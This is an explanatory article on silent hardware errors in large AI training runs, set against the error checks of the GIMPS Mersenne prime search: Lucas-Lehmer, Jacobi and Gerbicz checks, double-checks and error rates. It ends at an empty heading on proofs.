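# Detecting silent hardware errors in large model training with the methods of the GIMPS prime search

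## What is a silent hardware error, and why does it matter in large training runs?

A silent hardware error, usually called silent data corruption (SDC), is a wrong result that a chip produces without any error signal. The program therefore continues calculating with the wrong number. Operators of large data centres reported such errors in ordinary processors in 2021. The errors have since become a familiar problem in training large AI models, where thousands of accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the matrix arithmetic of AI) work for weeks or months on one calculation. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the developers of Google's Gemini models expected an SDC event every week or two at that scale.

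The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) met the same problem on much less powerful machines. Since 1996, volunteers have used their computers to search for very large primes of the form 2^P − 1. A single test can take weeks on the fastest computers and months on very old ones, according to GIMPS, and one wrong bit can spoil the answer. The project therefore checks its calculations and repeats many of them. Wikipedia's article *Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search* puts the error rate at about 1.5 percent for tests with no serious error reported and about 50 percent for the others. The question is which of these practices carry over to training AI models.

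### Silent errors, reported errors and crashes

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026) sorts hardware faults by outcome, following a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. A fault is benign if the program's output is still correct. It is corrected if the hardware finds and repairs it, and it is a detected unrecoverable error if the hardware finds it but cannot repair it, in which case the program normally stops. It is silent data corruption (SDC) if the output is wrong and no detector has caught it. A fault can also crash the program, for instance by making it try to read memory at an impossible address. Crashes and detected errors waste time, but the operators find out at once and can restart from the last saved state.

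Most software is written as if a processor either computes correctly or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) calls this assumption a fiction and says good manufacturing had long shielded programmers from processor errors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook traced missing files in a database to one core of one processor. The core correctly computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 52 as 142, but for 1.1 to the power 53 it returned 0 every time instead of 156. The program used this calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated files with a result of 0 as empty and skipped them, while the machine's logs showed no errors.

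A silent error can also cause a later crash that misleads engineers about its cause. At ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) found a defective GPU that made a mistake while sorting tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) among parts of a model. Two tables no longer matched in size, and the program stopped with an error message at a correct line of code. Engineers who see such a message look for a software bug, and Zheng and colleagues report that the search often takes days or weeks.

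### Why memory has protection and arithmetic mostly has none

Chips have good defences against errors in stored data and data in transit. The main defence for memory is the error-correcting code (ECC). When the hardware writes a word to memory, it also stores a few extra bits computed from the word. When it reads the word back, it recomputes those bits and compares them with the stored ones. The common version can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme in the memory and caches of recent NVIDIA GPUs. It also describes a related scheme for NVLink, the connection between GPUs inside one machine. Each packet carries a checksum, a small number computed from the whole block of data, and the link resends the packet if the checksum doesn't match on arrival. According to *Understanding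 Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), parity bits or ECC do a similar job on the network between machines.

All of these rely on the data coming out exactly as it went in. But a multiplication makes a new number, so there is no earlier copy to compare it with. The check bits of the two factors don't help, since in ordinary ECC they do not combine into the check bits of the product. When a faulty multiplier sends a wrong product to memory, the memory computes valid check bits for it, and ECC then protects the wrong number. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training language models, identifies the uncovered parts as arithmetic logic and pipeline registers, the small stores that hold values between the stages of a calculation.

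The obvious remedy is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, or three times and take the majority, but Tung and colleagues note that this doubles or triples the cost. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and few developers would want to buy another 16,000 just to check the first set's results.

A faulty chip can produce wrong results while its monitoring data looks normal. Zheng and colleagues found that clock speeds, temperatures, status registers and performance counters on defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters matched those of healthy devices. The counts of ECC memory errors were unrelated to the wrong results. The sample of 23 GPUs comes from a single company, but the finding is what one would expect if the fault is in logic that no sensor covers.

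### What makes a chip compute wrongly

Two kinds of hardware fault call for different responses. A transient fault is a one-off error on healthy hardware, such as a bit flipped by a particle from cosmic radiation. Rerunning the calculation on the same chip will almost certainly give the right answer. A defective device is a chip with a lasting fault that corrupts results repeatedly, though often at long intervals. Rerunning the calculation on that chip may give the same wrong answer, or a right answer that doesn't show the chip is healthy, so operators have to find the device and remove it. In ByteDance's experience, most silent data corruption (SDC) incidents come from defective devices, and Ma and colleagues likewise say that SDC in large-scale training usually results from latent hardware defects.

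*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of lasting faults. Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed. Some have a weak spot that fails in the first months of use. Others wear out as years of current and heat change their transistors and wiring. ByteDance's GPU vendor suspected a form of wear in which heavy computation gradually shifts the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

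At the level of the circuit, the simplest result is a point stuck permanently at 0 or at 1. A subtler one concerns timing. A chip works to a clock, and each signal has to reach its register before the tick at which the register stores it. A slightly degraded transistor switches late. As long as there is slack in the schedule nothing happens, but once the slack is gone the register stores a stale or half-formed value. How much slack there is depends on the supply voltage, the clock frequency and the temperature, so the same chip may pass a test in the morning and fail under a heavy load in the afternoon. It can depend on the numbers too, since only some inputs send a signal down the slow path. (That may be the reason why the 53rd power of 1.1 failed and the 52nd did not, though other defects could produce the same pattern.)

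Lasting faults also tend to be consistent, which can make them hard to detect. The blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes a case from Google in which one processor core encrypted data wrongly and then decrypted it with the matching mistake. The original text came back intact on that core, so a check run there would have passed every time, but decrypting the data on any other machine gave gibberish.

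### One training step on thousands of chips

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides each round of adjustment into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. In the forward pass, a batch of data goes through the model layer by layer, producing intermediate results called activations and finally the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's predictions were from the data. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

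That cycle is one training step, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. According to Hugging Face, a DeepSeek model was trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which works out to about 230,000 steps. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can resume after a failure.

No single accelerator could hold a large model or finish the work in a reasonable time, so developers split the job in several ways at once:

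- Data parallelism, as AMD's *Parallelism strategies for distributed training* describes it, splits the batch, so that each data-parallel group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive blocks of layers on different accelerators, which pass activations forward and gradients back.
- Tensor parallelism splits the individual weight matrices, so that several accelerators each compute a part of the same multiplication.

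Each group processes different data, so each computes a different gradient. Before updating the weights, the groups sum their gradients over the network in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every group the same total. In the simplest setup, each group then applies the same update to its own copy of the weights, so the copies stay identical bit for bit.

The number format matters as well. Computers store a fractional number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that holds its significant digits. The 32-bit format float32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, for a precision of about seven decimal digits. The 16-bit format bfloat16 also has 8 exponent bits, so its range is nearly the same, but it has only 7 fraction bits, for a precision of two or three decimal digits. In bfloat16 the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 again. Weight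 updates are often that small or smaller. For this reason, the default today, according to Hugging Face, is to do most of the computation in bfloat16 and keep an extra copy of the weights in float32 to receive the updates.

How much damage a wrong bit does depends on its position in the number. In bfloat16, flipping the last fraction bit of the number 3 changes it to about 3.016, while flipping the exponent bit worth 8 changes it to 768.

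### How one wrong value reaches every copy of the model

Suppose a run has 1,000 data-parallel groups, and a multiplier on one accelerator in group 17 returns a wrong value during the forward pass. The wrong activation is an input to the next layer, so the activations that depend on it are also wrong. If tensor parallelism splits that layer, the accelerators combine their partial results and all of them then hold the error. At the end of a pipeline stage, the error passes to the next set of chips. The backward pass then computes gradients from the stored activations, so group 17's gradient is wrong, possibly for a large part of the model.

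So far the other 999 groups are untouched. Then comes the all-reduce, after which every group holds the average

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1000.

If g₁₇ is off by e, then g is off by e/1000. All the groups apply the same slightly wrong update, so after one step every copy of the model contains the error.

Dividing by 1,000 makes the error smaller, and an error in the last fraction bit will usually disappear in the rounding. But a flip of the exponent bit worth 16 can make a value 65,536 times too large, and the averaged gradient for that weight would still be about 65 times its proper size. The effect also depends on where the error occurs. Tyagi and colleagues distinguish between a wrong activation, which the program uses and then discards, and a wrong weight gradient, which goes directly into the weights. However, a wrong activation can also make the weight gradient wrong, because the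 program uses activations to calculate gradients.

Some errors become visible at this point. If the faulty operation yields a NaN ("not a number", the special value for an undefined result), any sum that includes it is also NaN. Meta describes how a NaN spreads this way from one accelerator to its host machine and then to the entire cluster, until training halts. The halt is expensive, but nobody can overlook it. Such visible errors seem to be the exception. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Only 1 percent were NaN or infinity; about half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. Real defects may be distributed differently from simulated ones, but a program that checked results only for NaNs and infinities would probably miss most of them.

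The error can also outlast the step in which it arose. Common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, so a wrong gradient also affects later updates. The next checkpoint stores the wrong weights and those averages, and restarting from it restores both. A checksum on the checkpoint file would not catch the error, because the file contains exactly what the program wrote. The effect on the finished model varies. In *TrainSDC*, some errors faded as training went on and others left lasting damage.

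Comparing the copies of the model with each other is a sensible test that takes little compute, but it also misses some errors. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes doing this periodically with checksums of the weights. The comparison exposes an accelerator that makes an error after the all-reduce, while it updates its own copy, because that copy then differs from the others. If the error happens before the all-reduce, like the one in group 17, all 1,000 copies end up with the same wrong weights, and the checksums match. The most direct way to find such an error is to compute group 17's share of the batch again on a different chip and compare the results.

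## How did GIMPS check its calculations, and what do its error rates mean?

GIMPS has repeated calculations on different machines since its first year, and comparing the results gave it an estimate of how often a run goes wrong. Until 2018 its runs relied on one algorithm, the Lucas-Lehmer test. Working through the test by hand for a small number shows why one wrong step spoils a run of several weeks.

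### The Lucas-Lehmer test

The test decides whether a Mersenne number, M = 2^P − 1, is prime without looking for its factors. It starts from 4. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by M:

S₀ = 4, Sₙ = (Sₙ₋₁² − 2) mod M

If P is an odd prime, M is prime exactly when the number reached after P − 2 steps is 0. Cook's *The bad version of a good test* (2025) credits the theorem to Derrick Henry Lehmer, who proved it in 1930. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, the project's own description of its methods, uses 2^7 − 1 = 127 as the example:

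4 → 14 → 67 → 42 → 111 → 0

For example, the 67 is the remainder of 14² − 2 = 194 after division by 127. After five steps the result is 0, so 127 is prime.

Now suppose that a faulty chip returns 66 instead of 67 and makes no other mistake. The sequence continues 36, 24, 66, and the program reports a prime as composite. Errors in training can fade, but the later steps of a Lucas-Lehmer test don't correct a wrong value. If S is off by e, the next number is off by e(2S + e), and taking the remainder scatters that difference over all the digits. The error disappears at the next step if the wrong number is the exact negative of the right one, because the two have the same square, but this is practically impossible with numbers as large as those GIMPS tests.

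The largest prime known in March 2026, 2^136,279,841 − 1, has 41,024,320 digits according to *Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search*. A Lucas-Lehmer test of it takes more than 136 million squarings, all of which must be correct. For 98.5 percent of such tests to end correctly, the machines can get only about one squaring in nine billion wrong.

A run spoiled by an error almost always ends in a large number other than 0, so GIMPS reports the candidate as composite. That verdict is usually still correct because nearly all candidates are composite, but if the candidate is prime, GIMPS misses it. GIMPS compares the last 64 bits of the final number, called the residue, and counts a run as wrong if its residue is wrong. The error rates therefore measure how reliably the machines calculate. A rate that counted only wrong verdicts would be close to zero.

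### Checking each squaring

Prime95, the main GIMPS program, makes several invariant checks while it runs, which test conditions that every correct calculation satisfies. Two of them concern the squaring, which takes nearly all the running time. Squaring a number of 41 million digits by the school method would take more than a quadrillion small multiplications, so Prime95 uses a fast Fourier transform (FFT) instead. It splits the number into pieces, and the FFT converts them into a form where squaring each piece separately squares the whole number. An inverse transform then converts the result back into ordinary pieces.

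The FFT uses floating-point numbers, so results that should be whole numbers come out slightly off, such as 5283.02 instead of 5283. The program rounds each result to the nearest whole number and records the distance between the two. If the true error exceeds 0.5, the result rounds to the wrong whole number, but the recorded distance is still at most 0.5. A true error of 0.6 is recorded as 0.4, and a true error of 0.7 is recorded as 0.3, which looks harmless. GIMPS therefore leaves a margin below 0.5 and has the program report an error when the largest recorded distance exceeds 0.4.

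The roundoff check was originally meant to catch an FFT that was too short, and therefore too imprecise, for the size of the number. It also catches many hardware faults. If a chip miscalculates one value mid-transform, the inverse transform spreads the error over all the outputs, and unless the error is tiny, many of them will no longer be close to a whole number. Prime95 runs this check every 128 steps, or every step when the exponent is within 0.5 percent of the largest the FFT can handle.

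A large rounding error doesn't prove that the hardware is faulty, since a short FFT can also cause one. Ernst Mayer, who wrote another program for testing Mersenne numbers, argued on the project's mailing list that the average rounding error is a better guide to the risk from a short FFT than the maximum, which depends on rare extreme values. He still advised computing the maximum at every step, to be safe.

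Prime95 tells the two causes apart by repeating part of the calculation. According to the program's instructions by George Woltman, who founded GIMPS and wrote Prime95, it waits five minutes after an error and then resumes from its last save file, which by default is at most half an hour old. If the calculation itself caused the rounding error, an error of the same size will recur at the same step, and the program then prints a message to disregard it. An error that doesn't recur was probably caused by a hardware fault.

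The sum check tests whether the numbers that come out of the squaring add up to the square of the sum of those that went in. For example, 23 can be squared by multiplying its digits 2 and 3 with each other in every combination, without carrying. This gives 4 hundreds, 12 tens and 9 units, or 400 + 120 + 9 = 529. The digits of 23 add up to 5, and the uncarried results add up to 4 + 12 + 9 = 25, which is 5 squared. The same relation holds for the pieces that go into an FFT. Adding up the sums takes one addition for each piece, which takes little time compared with the transform, and a single wrong output will nearly always change the total. When the sums disagree by more than rounding can explain, Prime95 reports SUM(INPUTS) != SUM(OUTPUTS).

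Both checks test whether the program squared a number correctly, so they miss faults that change one whole number into another between squarings, for example while the program carries digits or while the number is in unprotected memory. The program then squares the wrong number correctly, so the sums agree and the rounding errors are small.

Some of the faster FFTs later introduced in version 26.2 of GIMPS's program allowed less checking at each step, according to *New features in Version 29.3 of prime95.exe*, a history of the program's versions. Users could still switch on the sum check, but it made a test about 2 to 5 percent slower.

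### The Jacobi check

Version 29.3 added a check that doesn't depend on how the program does its squaring. It uses the Jacobi symbol, a function whose value is always 1, −1 or 0. For a prime modulus, the symbol of a number is 0 if the modulus divides the number. Otherwise it is 1 if the number has the same remainder as some square, and −1 if it doesn't. Modulo 7, for example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave only the remainders 1, 2 and 4, so the table in *Jacobi symbol* gives 1 for these three numbers and −1 for 3, 5 and 6.

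For a composite modulus, the symbol is the product of the symbols for its prime factors. Lindstrøm and Chalkias point out that a value of 1 then no longer proves that a number is a square. The check still works because it needs only two rules, which hold for any odd modulus M. If J(a) is the symbol of a modulo M, then J(ab) = J(a) × J(b), and J(a²) = 1 when a shares no factor with M. A computer can also calculate J(a) quickly without knowing the factors of M, which matters because nobody knows yet whether M is prime.

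Take any Lucas-Lehmer number from S₁ onward and subtract 2 from its successor:

Sₙ₊₁ − 2 = Sₙ² − 4 = (Sₙ − 2)(Sₙ + 2)

Since Sₙ came from squaring Sₙ₋₁ and subtracting 2, the last factor, Sₙ + 2, is simply Sₙ₋₁². So

Sₙ₊₁ − 2 = (Sₙ − 2) × Sₙ₋₁²

The square contributes a factor of 1 to the symbol, so J(Sₙ₊₁ − 2) = J(Sₙ − 2) at every step.

The value of J(Sₙ − 2) follows from the first step, where S₁ − 2 = 12 = 3 × 2², so J(12) = J(3). Quadratic reciprocity relates the symbol of 3 modulo M to the symbol of M modulo 3. Both 3 and M leave the remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the two symbols have opposite signs. Because P is odd, M leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 3, and 1 is a square, so the symbol of M modulo 3 is 1. Hence J(3) = −1, and J(Sₙ − 2) stays at −1 at every step. If the program finds 1, an error has occurred.

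In the example with 127, the check catches some errors but not others. When the faulty chip returned 66 instead of 67, subtracting 2 gave 64, which is a square, so the symbol is 1 and the check exposes the error. If the chip had returned 68, subtracting 2 would have given 66, whose symbol modulo 127 is −1, as it should be. The sequence would then continue 50, 85, 111, giving a wrong final answer, but the check would miss the error because the symbol would be −1 at every step.

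About half of all possible wrong numbers have the symbol −1, so GIMPS gives the check a 50 percent chance of detecting an error. Repeating the check doesn't improve the odds. The symbol can take either sign at the step with the error and again at the next step, because the wrong number plus 2 is no longer the square of its predecessor. After that, the chip is calculating correctly from a wrong number, so the derivation above applies to the new sequence too, and the symbol stays fixed. A check made an hour later will give the same answer as one made three weeks later.

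The Jacobi check has a separate 50% chance of catching a later error, but catching it may not make the final result correct. Prime95 keeps two additional save files that have passed the check and can go back to one of them. If the check missed an earlier error, the save file contains it too, so the program corrects the later error but continues with the earlier one.

The check takes about 30 seconds and runs twice a day, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the computing time. It is well worth that time because it catches half of the errors that got past everything else. Because it misses the other half, GIMPS still had to repeat the whole run.

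### The double-check

A double-check is a second full Lucas-Lehmer test of the same number, and it takes as long as the first. Each run sends its 64-bit residue to PrimeNet, the project's central server. GIMPS accepts the result if the two residues match, and otherwise assigns the test again until two residues do. Two unrelated wrong runs would match by accident about once in 18 billion billion comparisons, which is rare enough to ignore.

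Earlier records were weaker evidence because some accepted residues had only 16 bits or fewer. Brian Beesley, a volunteer whom Gordon quotes in a 2001 mailing-list message, had run a third test on thousands of small exponents, including some with these short residues, and found only a handful of incorrect matches.

The second run normally uses someone else's computer, because a defective device may make the same mistake twice. Woltman (1999) reports in *On the Discovery of the 38th Known Mersenne Prime* that faster machines did first tests while medium-speed ones repeated older tests. GIMPS says the double-check usually came about eight years after the first test. By then, the exponents were small enough for a slow PC to test in reasonable time. The backlog remains long. In March 2026, all prime exponents below about 139.8 million had been tested at least once, but only those below about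 80.2 million had been tested twice.

Repeating a run on different hardware doesn't protect against a bug in the software that both machines use. GIMPS therefore starts each run by shifting the bits of S₀ to the left by a random number of places, which multiplies S₀ by a power of 2. Because 2^P leaves the remainder 1 modulo 2^P − 1, any bits that fall off the left end come back on the right, so the shift loses no information.

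In the example's step from 67 to 42, 67 is 1000011 in seven bits, and rotating it by one place gives 0000111, or 7. Squaring doubles the shift to two places, so the program must subtract 2 shifted by two places, which is 8. It gets 49 − 8 = 41, which is 42 rotated by two places. The program undoes the rotation at the end, so a correct run gives the same residue as an unshifted one. But the FFT works on different numbers in the two runs, so a bug that depends on the data is unlikely to produce the same wrong residue in both.

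Two wrong runs can still produce the same residue. GIMPS's record for one exponent shows the usual procedure. A first test in 1998 and a second in March 2002 gave different residues, and a third in April 2002 agreed with the first. The same record lists three runs that one volunteer made with the program Glucas. The run with no shift gave the correct residue, but two runs with different nonzero shifts gave the same wrong one, probably because of the code that handled the shifts. If the server had relied on those two runs alone, it would have accepted a wrong result.

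Prime95 had a larger accident of this kind with version 17. GIMPS's *The Mersenne Newsletter, issue #15* (1999) reported that a bug affected about 11,000 of the 59,000 results for exponents above 4,194,304, nearly one in five and far more than hardware errors ever spoiled. A double-check with the same faulty version might have exposed the errors, but a second program is better protection, and GIMPS requires one for new primes. For the 38th known Mersenne prime, three parties repeated the test with three other programs, on a Cray supercomputer, an Alpha workstation and an IBM machine.

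The opposite mistake, reporting a composite number as prime, is much rarer, because a random error has almost no chance of producing exactly 0. It happened in 2003, seven and a half years into the project. The changes that followed, listed in GIMPS's version history, show that the old program tested whether the final number equalled 0 and that its compiler treated NaN as equal to 0, so thoroughly corrupted data could look like a prime.

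### Where the 1.5 and 50 percent come from

Prime95 counts the errors its checks report and sends the counts with the residue, so GIMPS can separate flagged runs, those with at least one reported error, from unflagged ones. GIMPS's page gives historical error rates of about 1.5 percent for unflagged runs and 50 percent for flagged ones. According to *Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search*, these rates come from double-checks.

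GIMPS's early error figures were rough. In the summer of 1996, Woltman told volunteers in *Mersenne Newsletters* that the project had already found more than 100 wrong results (Woltman, 1996). That autumn he sent 6,000 residues to David Slowinski, who had been searching for Mersenne primes on his company's supercomputers. Slowinski could check 5,000 of them and found fewer than 50 mismatches. Woltman called this a combined error rate of less than 1 percent, since an error on either side could cause a mismatch.

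This is the only sample whose size GIMPS appears to have published. It doesn't separate flagged runs from unflagged ones, and it predates a revision of the per-step checks that Woltman announced in January 1997. The runs were also shorter than later ones, which probably lowered the error rate, because a machine that makes errors at random moments spoils more of its runs when each run takes longer. A rate per test therefore doesn't apply directly to tests of another length.

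Later estimates for runs without reported errors were somewhat higher. In the 1999 newsletter Woltman still wrote that about 1 in 100 earlier tests was wrong, but version 22.9 of Prime95 gave a rate of 1.8 percent for a clean run. Gordon's 2001 message has a similar figure, 1.78 percent, but the agreement is a coincidence. Gordon had 338 completed double-checks, and his machines had found factors for 12 other numbers. He guessed that half of the 12 represented earlier errors and divided 6 by 338. His figure therefore counts missed factors rather than wrong residues, and it is based on only six cases.

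Woltman first gave the 50 percent figure as a guess, in a mailing-list message that Mayer quotes in his reply about rounding errors. Woltman defined a serious error as a failed sum check or a roundoff above 0.4. He had put every exponent with such an error back in the queue for a new first test, and he thought the original result had "very roughly a 50% chance of being correct". GIMPS's page later gave about the same figure as a historical rate. This figure is unrelated to the Jacobi check's 50 percent chance of catching an error, which follows from number theory.

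Half of the flagged runs still produced correct results. The program goes back to a save file after each reported error, so a run with no other errors ends correctly. Some flags are also false alarms. The other half of the runs went wrong, presumably because a machine that makes one error the checks detect is likely to make others they miss.

GIMPS's page doesn't give the number of runs behind the two rates, the years they cover or the share of runs with a flag. The years matter because version 29.3 added the Jacobi check, which should catch about half of the errors that the older checks missed. The 1.5 percent seems likely to come mostly from runs before that version. If so, the rate for later unflagged runs should be nearer 0.75 percent.

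### What the rates mean for repeating runs

A second run finds a wrong result about half the time if the first run was flagged, and about 1.5 percent of the time if it wasn't. GIMPS therefore has to repeat about two flagged runs to find an error, compared with about 67 unflagged ones. Woltman was right to put flagged exponents back in the queue at once and let the others wait for years.

How many errors he could find that way depends on the missing number, the share of runs with a flag. If it is f, the share of all runs with a wrong result is

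0.5 × f + 0.015 × (1 − f)

The table works this out for 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs flagged | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, unflagged | Wrong overall | Share of wrong runs that had a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 149 | 2.0% | 25% |
| 3% | 150 | 146 | 3.0% | 51% |
| 5% | 250 | 143 | 3.9% | 64% |
| 10% | 500 | 135 | 6.4% | 79% |

If 1 percent of runs are flagged, repeating only those runs takes almost no extra computation but finds only a quarter of the wrong results. If 5 percent are flagged, it finds nearly two thirds. In both cases it misses the 1.5 percent of unflagged runs that are wrong, which can be found only by double-checking every run.

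GIMPS describes the old chance of missing a prime on the first test as 1 or 2 percent, which hints at which row is closest. An overall rate of 2 percent corresponds to about 1 percent of runs with a flag. But GIMPS repeated flagged runs anyway, so its 1 or 2 percent figure may exclude them, in which case we can't use it to estimate f.

The table also shows why 1.5 percent is not the share of errors that the checks missed. In the first row, 149 runs were wrong but had no flag, and at most 100 flagged runs had a real error, including those that recovered. The checks therefore flagged at most 40 percent of the runs with a real error. In the row for 5 percent, the limit is 78 percent. The two published rates are compatible with both rather poor checks and fairly good ones.

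Volunteers ran GIMPS on everything from well-cooled workstations to overclocked home computers, and the discussion so far ignores these differences. Woltman advised anyone who got several errors in each test to give the machine less strenuous work, such as looking for small factors.

An average error rate can hide large differences between computers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 970 of 1,000 computers get 0.5 percent of their unflagged runs wrong, and the other 30 get 35 percent wrong. The average is about 1.5 percent, the same as the published rate, but 3 percent of the computers produce about two thirds of the wrong results. The published rate is then three times too high for most participants and more than twenty times too low for the rest.

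In this example, before any double-check, the chance that a given computer's next unflagged run will be wrong is 1.5 percent. Once a double-check has proved one of its results wrong, the chance that it is one of the 30 bad machines rises from 3 to 68 percent, and the chance that its next result will be wrong rises to about 24 percent. Its earlier results also become suspect, and repeating those first would find far more errors than repeating unflagged runs chosen at random.

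## How did GIMPS make most double-checks unnecessary?

Between 2018 and 2021, GIMPS replaced the Lucas-Lehmer test with a test that consists only of repeated squaring. The new test takes as long as the old one and gives a slightly weaker answer, but it allows a check during the run that catches practically every hardware error in the squarings. The Jacobi check caught about half. The new test also lets a volunteer's computer produce a proof of its result, which GIMPS can verify in a small fraction of the time a double-check takes.

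### A test made only of squarings

The new test uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If M is a prime greater than 3, then 3^(M − 1) leaves the remainder 1 after division by M, so 3^(M + 1) leaves the remainder 9. For a Mersenne number, M + 1 is 2^P, and raising a number to the power 2^P takes P squarings. The program therefore starts from 3, squares P times, keeps only the remainder each time, and looks at whether it ends at 9. *PRP test for Mersenne numbers*, part of the documentation for a GIMPS program, gives the sequence for 127:

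3 → 9 → 81 → 84 → 71 → 88 → 124 → 9

For 2^11 − 1 = 2047, the sequence ends at 929, so 2047 is composite (it is 23 × 89).

Any result other than 9 proves that M is composite. A result of 9 makes M only a probable prime (PRP), because a composite number could also give 9, though nobody knows whether any composite Mersenne number does. GIMPS therefore runs Lucas-Lehmer tests on every probable prime. There are so few of them that these tests add almost nothing to the total work.

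The PRP test is weaker than the test it replaced and takes the same amount of computation, so GIMPS needed another reason to switch. Preda (2024), who wrote the software described in *GpuOwl/PRPLL, GPU software used to find the largest prime number*, explains that GIMPS first adopted the PRP test because of an error check that Robert Gerbicz had discovered, and later added the proofs.

### The Gerbicz check

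The check rests on a rule from school algebra: the square of a product is the product of the squares. Suppose the program stores the starting value and then the value after every L squarings. Call the stored values v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. Each follows from the one before by L squarings, so

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ^(2^L) mod M

Testing each of these equations separately would mean repeating the whole run. But the program can multiply them all together and test the result once:

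v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ = (v₀ × v₁ × … × vₖ₋₁)^(2^L) mod M

The right-hand side takes only L squarings, however many stored values the product contains.

With L = 2, the stored values for 127 are 3, 81, 71 and 124. The product of the last three, 81 × 71 × 124, leaves 19 after division by 127. The product of the first three, 3 × 81 × 71, leaves 108. Squaring 108 twice, taking the remainder each time, gives 107 and then 19, which matches the remainder of the first product.

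Now suppose the third squaring returns 85 instead of 84, and every other squaring is correct.

| Squarings done | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 3 | 9 | 81 | 84 | 71 | 88 | 124 | 9 |
| Run with one error | 3 | 9 | 81 | 85 | 113 | 69 | 62 | 34 |

The faulty run ends at 34, so without a check the program would report 127 as composite. The stored values are now 3, 81, 113 and 62. Modulo 127, the last three multiply to 50 and the first three multiply to 27. Squaring 27 twice gives 94 and then 73. Since 50 is not 73, the program detects an error.

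The mismatch would occur with other numbers too. The error made only one equation false, the one that takes 81 to the next stored value, which should have been 71 and came out as 113. The next equation is still true, because the program calculated 62 correctly from 113. When the program multiplies all the equations together, the one false equation makes the whole product false by the same factor. (Modulo 127, 50 and 73 are in the same ratio as 113 and 71.) The check therefore always catches a single wrong stored value, unless that value is 0. A 0 turns all later values and both products into 0, so a program has to look for zeros separately.

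Several errors between two checks could cancel each other, but only if their factors multiplied to 1. Random errors will practically never do that with a modulus of 41 million digits. The check is also likely to catch a defective device that makes the same mistake whenever it processes the same data, because the check squares different numbers from those in the run.

### What the check costs and what it saves

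The program doesn't have to keep all the stored values, because it keeps a running product and multiplies it by the current value every L squarings. *On the Gerbicz error check* describes testing the equation after every L of these multiplications, or every L² squarings. By then the program has made L extra multiplications, and the test takes about L more squarings, so the overhead is about 2L operations for every L² squarings, or 2/L of the work. For L = 1000, that is 0.2 percent.

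If the two sides agree, the program saves its current state as verified. If they differ, it goes back to the last verified state and repeats the squarings from there. With L = 1000 it loses at most a million squarings, less than 1 percent of a test the size of the one that found the record prime. An error in the running product or in the check itself also makes the two sides differ, but such a false alarm wastes only a little time and does not affect the result.

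According to GIMPS's notes on version 29.4 of Prime95, the Gerbicz check almost guarantees correct results even on flaky hardware. A rough calculation supports this. On a bad machine that makes one random error in every 10 million squarings, a test of 2^136,279,841 − 1 would contain nearly 14 errors on average, and a Lucas-Lehmer run without any checks would give the correct result about once in 800,000 attempts. With the Gerbicz check, about one in ten stretches of a million squarings fails and has to run again, so the test takes roughly a tenth longer but ends with the correct residue.

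GIMPS puts the reliability of PRP results at "99.999+%", which means that fewer than one run in 100,000 would be wrong, compared with about 1.5 percent of unflagged Lucas-Lehmer runs. GIMPS does not explain how it arrived at the figure. Counting mismatches alone could hardly have established it, because 95 percent confidence would require about 300,000 double-checked runs without a single mismatch. GIMPS recorded 229 first tests on one recent day, and at that pace 300,000 would take more than three and a half years. The figure probably rests at least partly on the mathematics of the check, which supports it well for errors in the squarings but does not cover a fault that corrupts the final number after the last check.

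### Why the check needs exact, repeated squaring

The Lucas-Lehmer test also squares at every step, but it then subtracts 2, so applying the step to two numbers and multiplying the results no longer gives the same answer as multiplying the numbers first. For example, squaring and subtracting 2 turns 3 and 5 into 7 and 23, whose product is 161, but it turns 15, the product of 3 and 5, into 223. Preda notes that the most efficient form of the Gerbicz check therefore works for PRP tests but not for Lucas-Lehmer tests.

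Li and Gallot (2022), in *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme*, extended the method from pure squaring to tests that sometimes multiply by a fixed starting number after a squaring. The positions of these extra multiplications are known in advance, so the verifier can combine them into one correction factor. PrimeGrid, another volunteer search for primes, adopted the scheme together with a matching proof, and its throughput doubled.

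The test works because the whole computation repeats one operation, squaring, and the square of a product equals the product of the squares. This allows thousands of separate equations to be combined into one. The test also depends on exact arithmetic. The program rounds the FFT's output to whole numbers after every squaring, so the two sides of the test must agree in every digit. A training step as a whole has no such structure, although the matrix products within it can be checked with little compute.

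### Proofs in place of second runs

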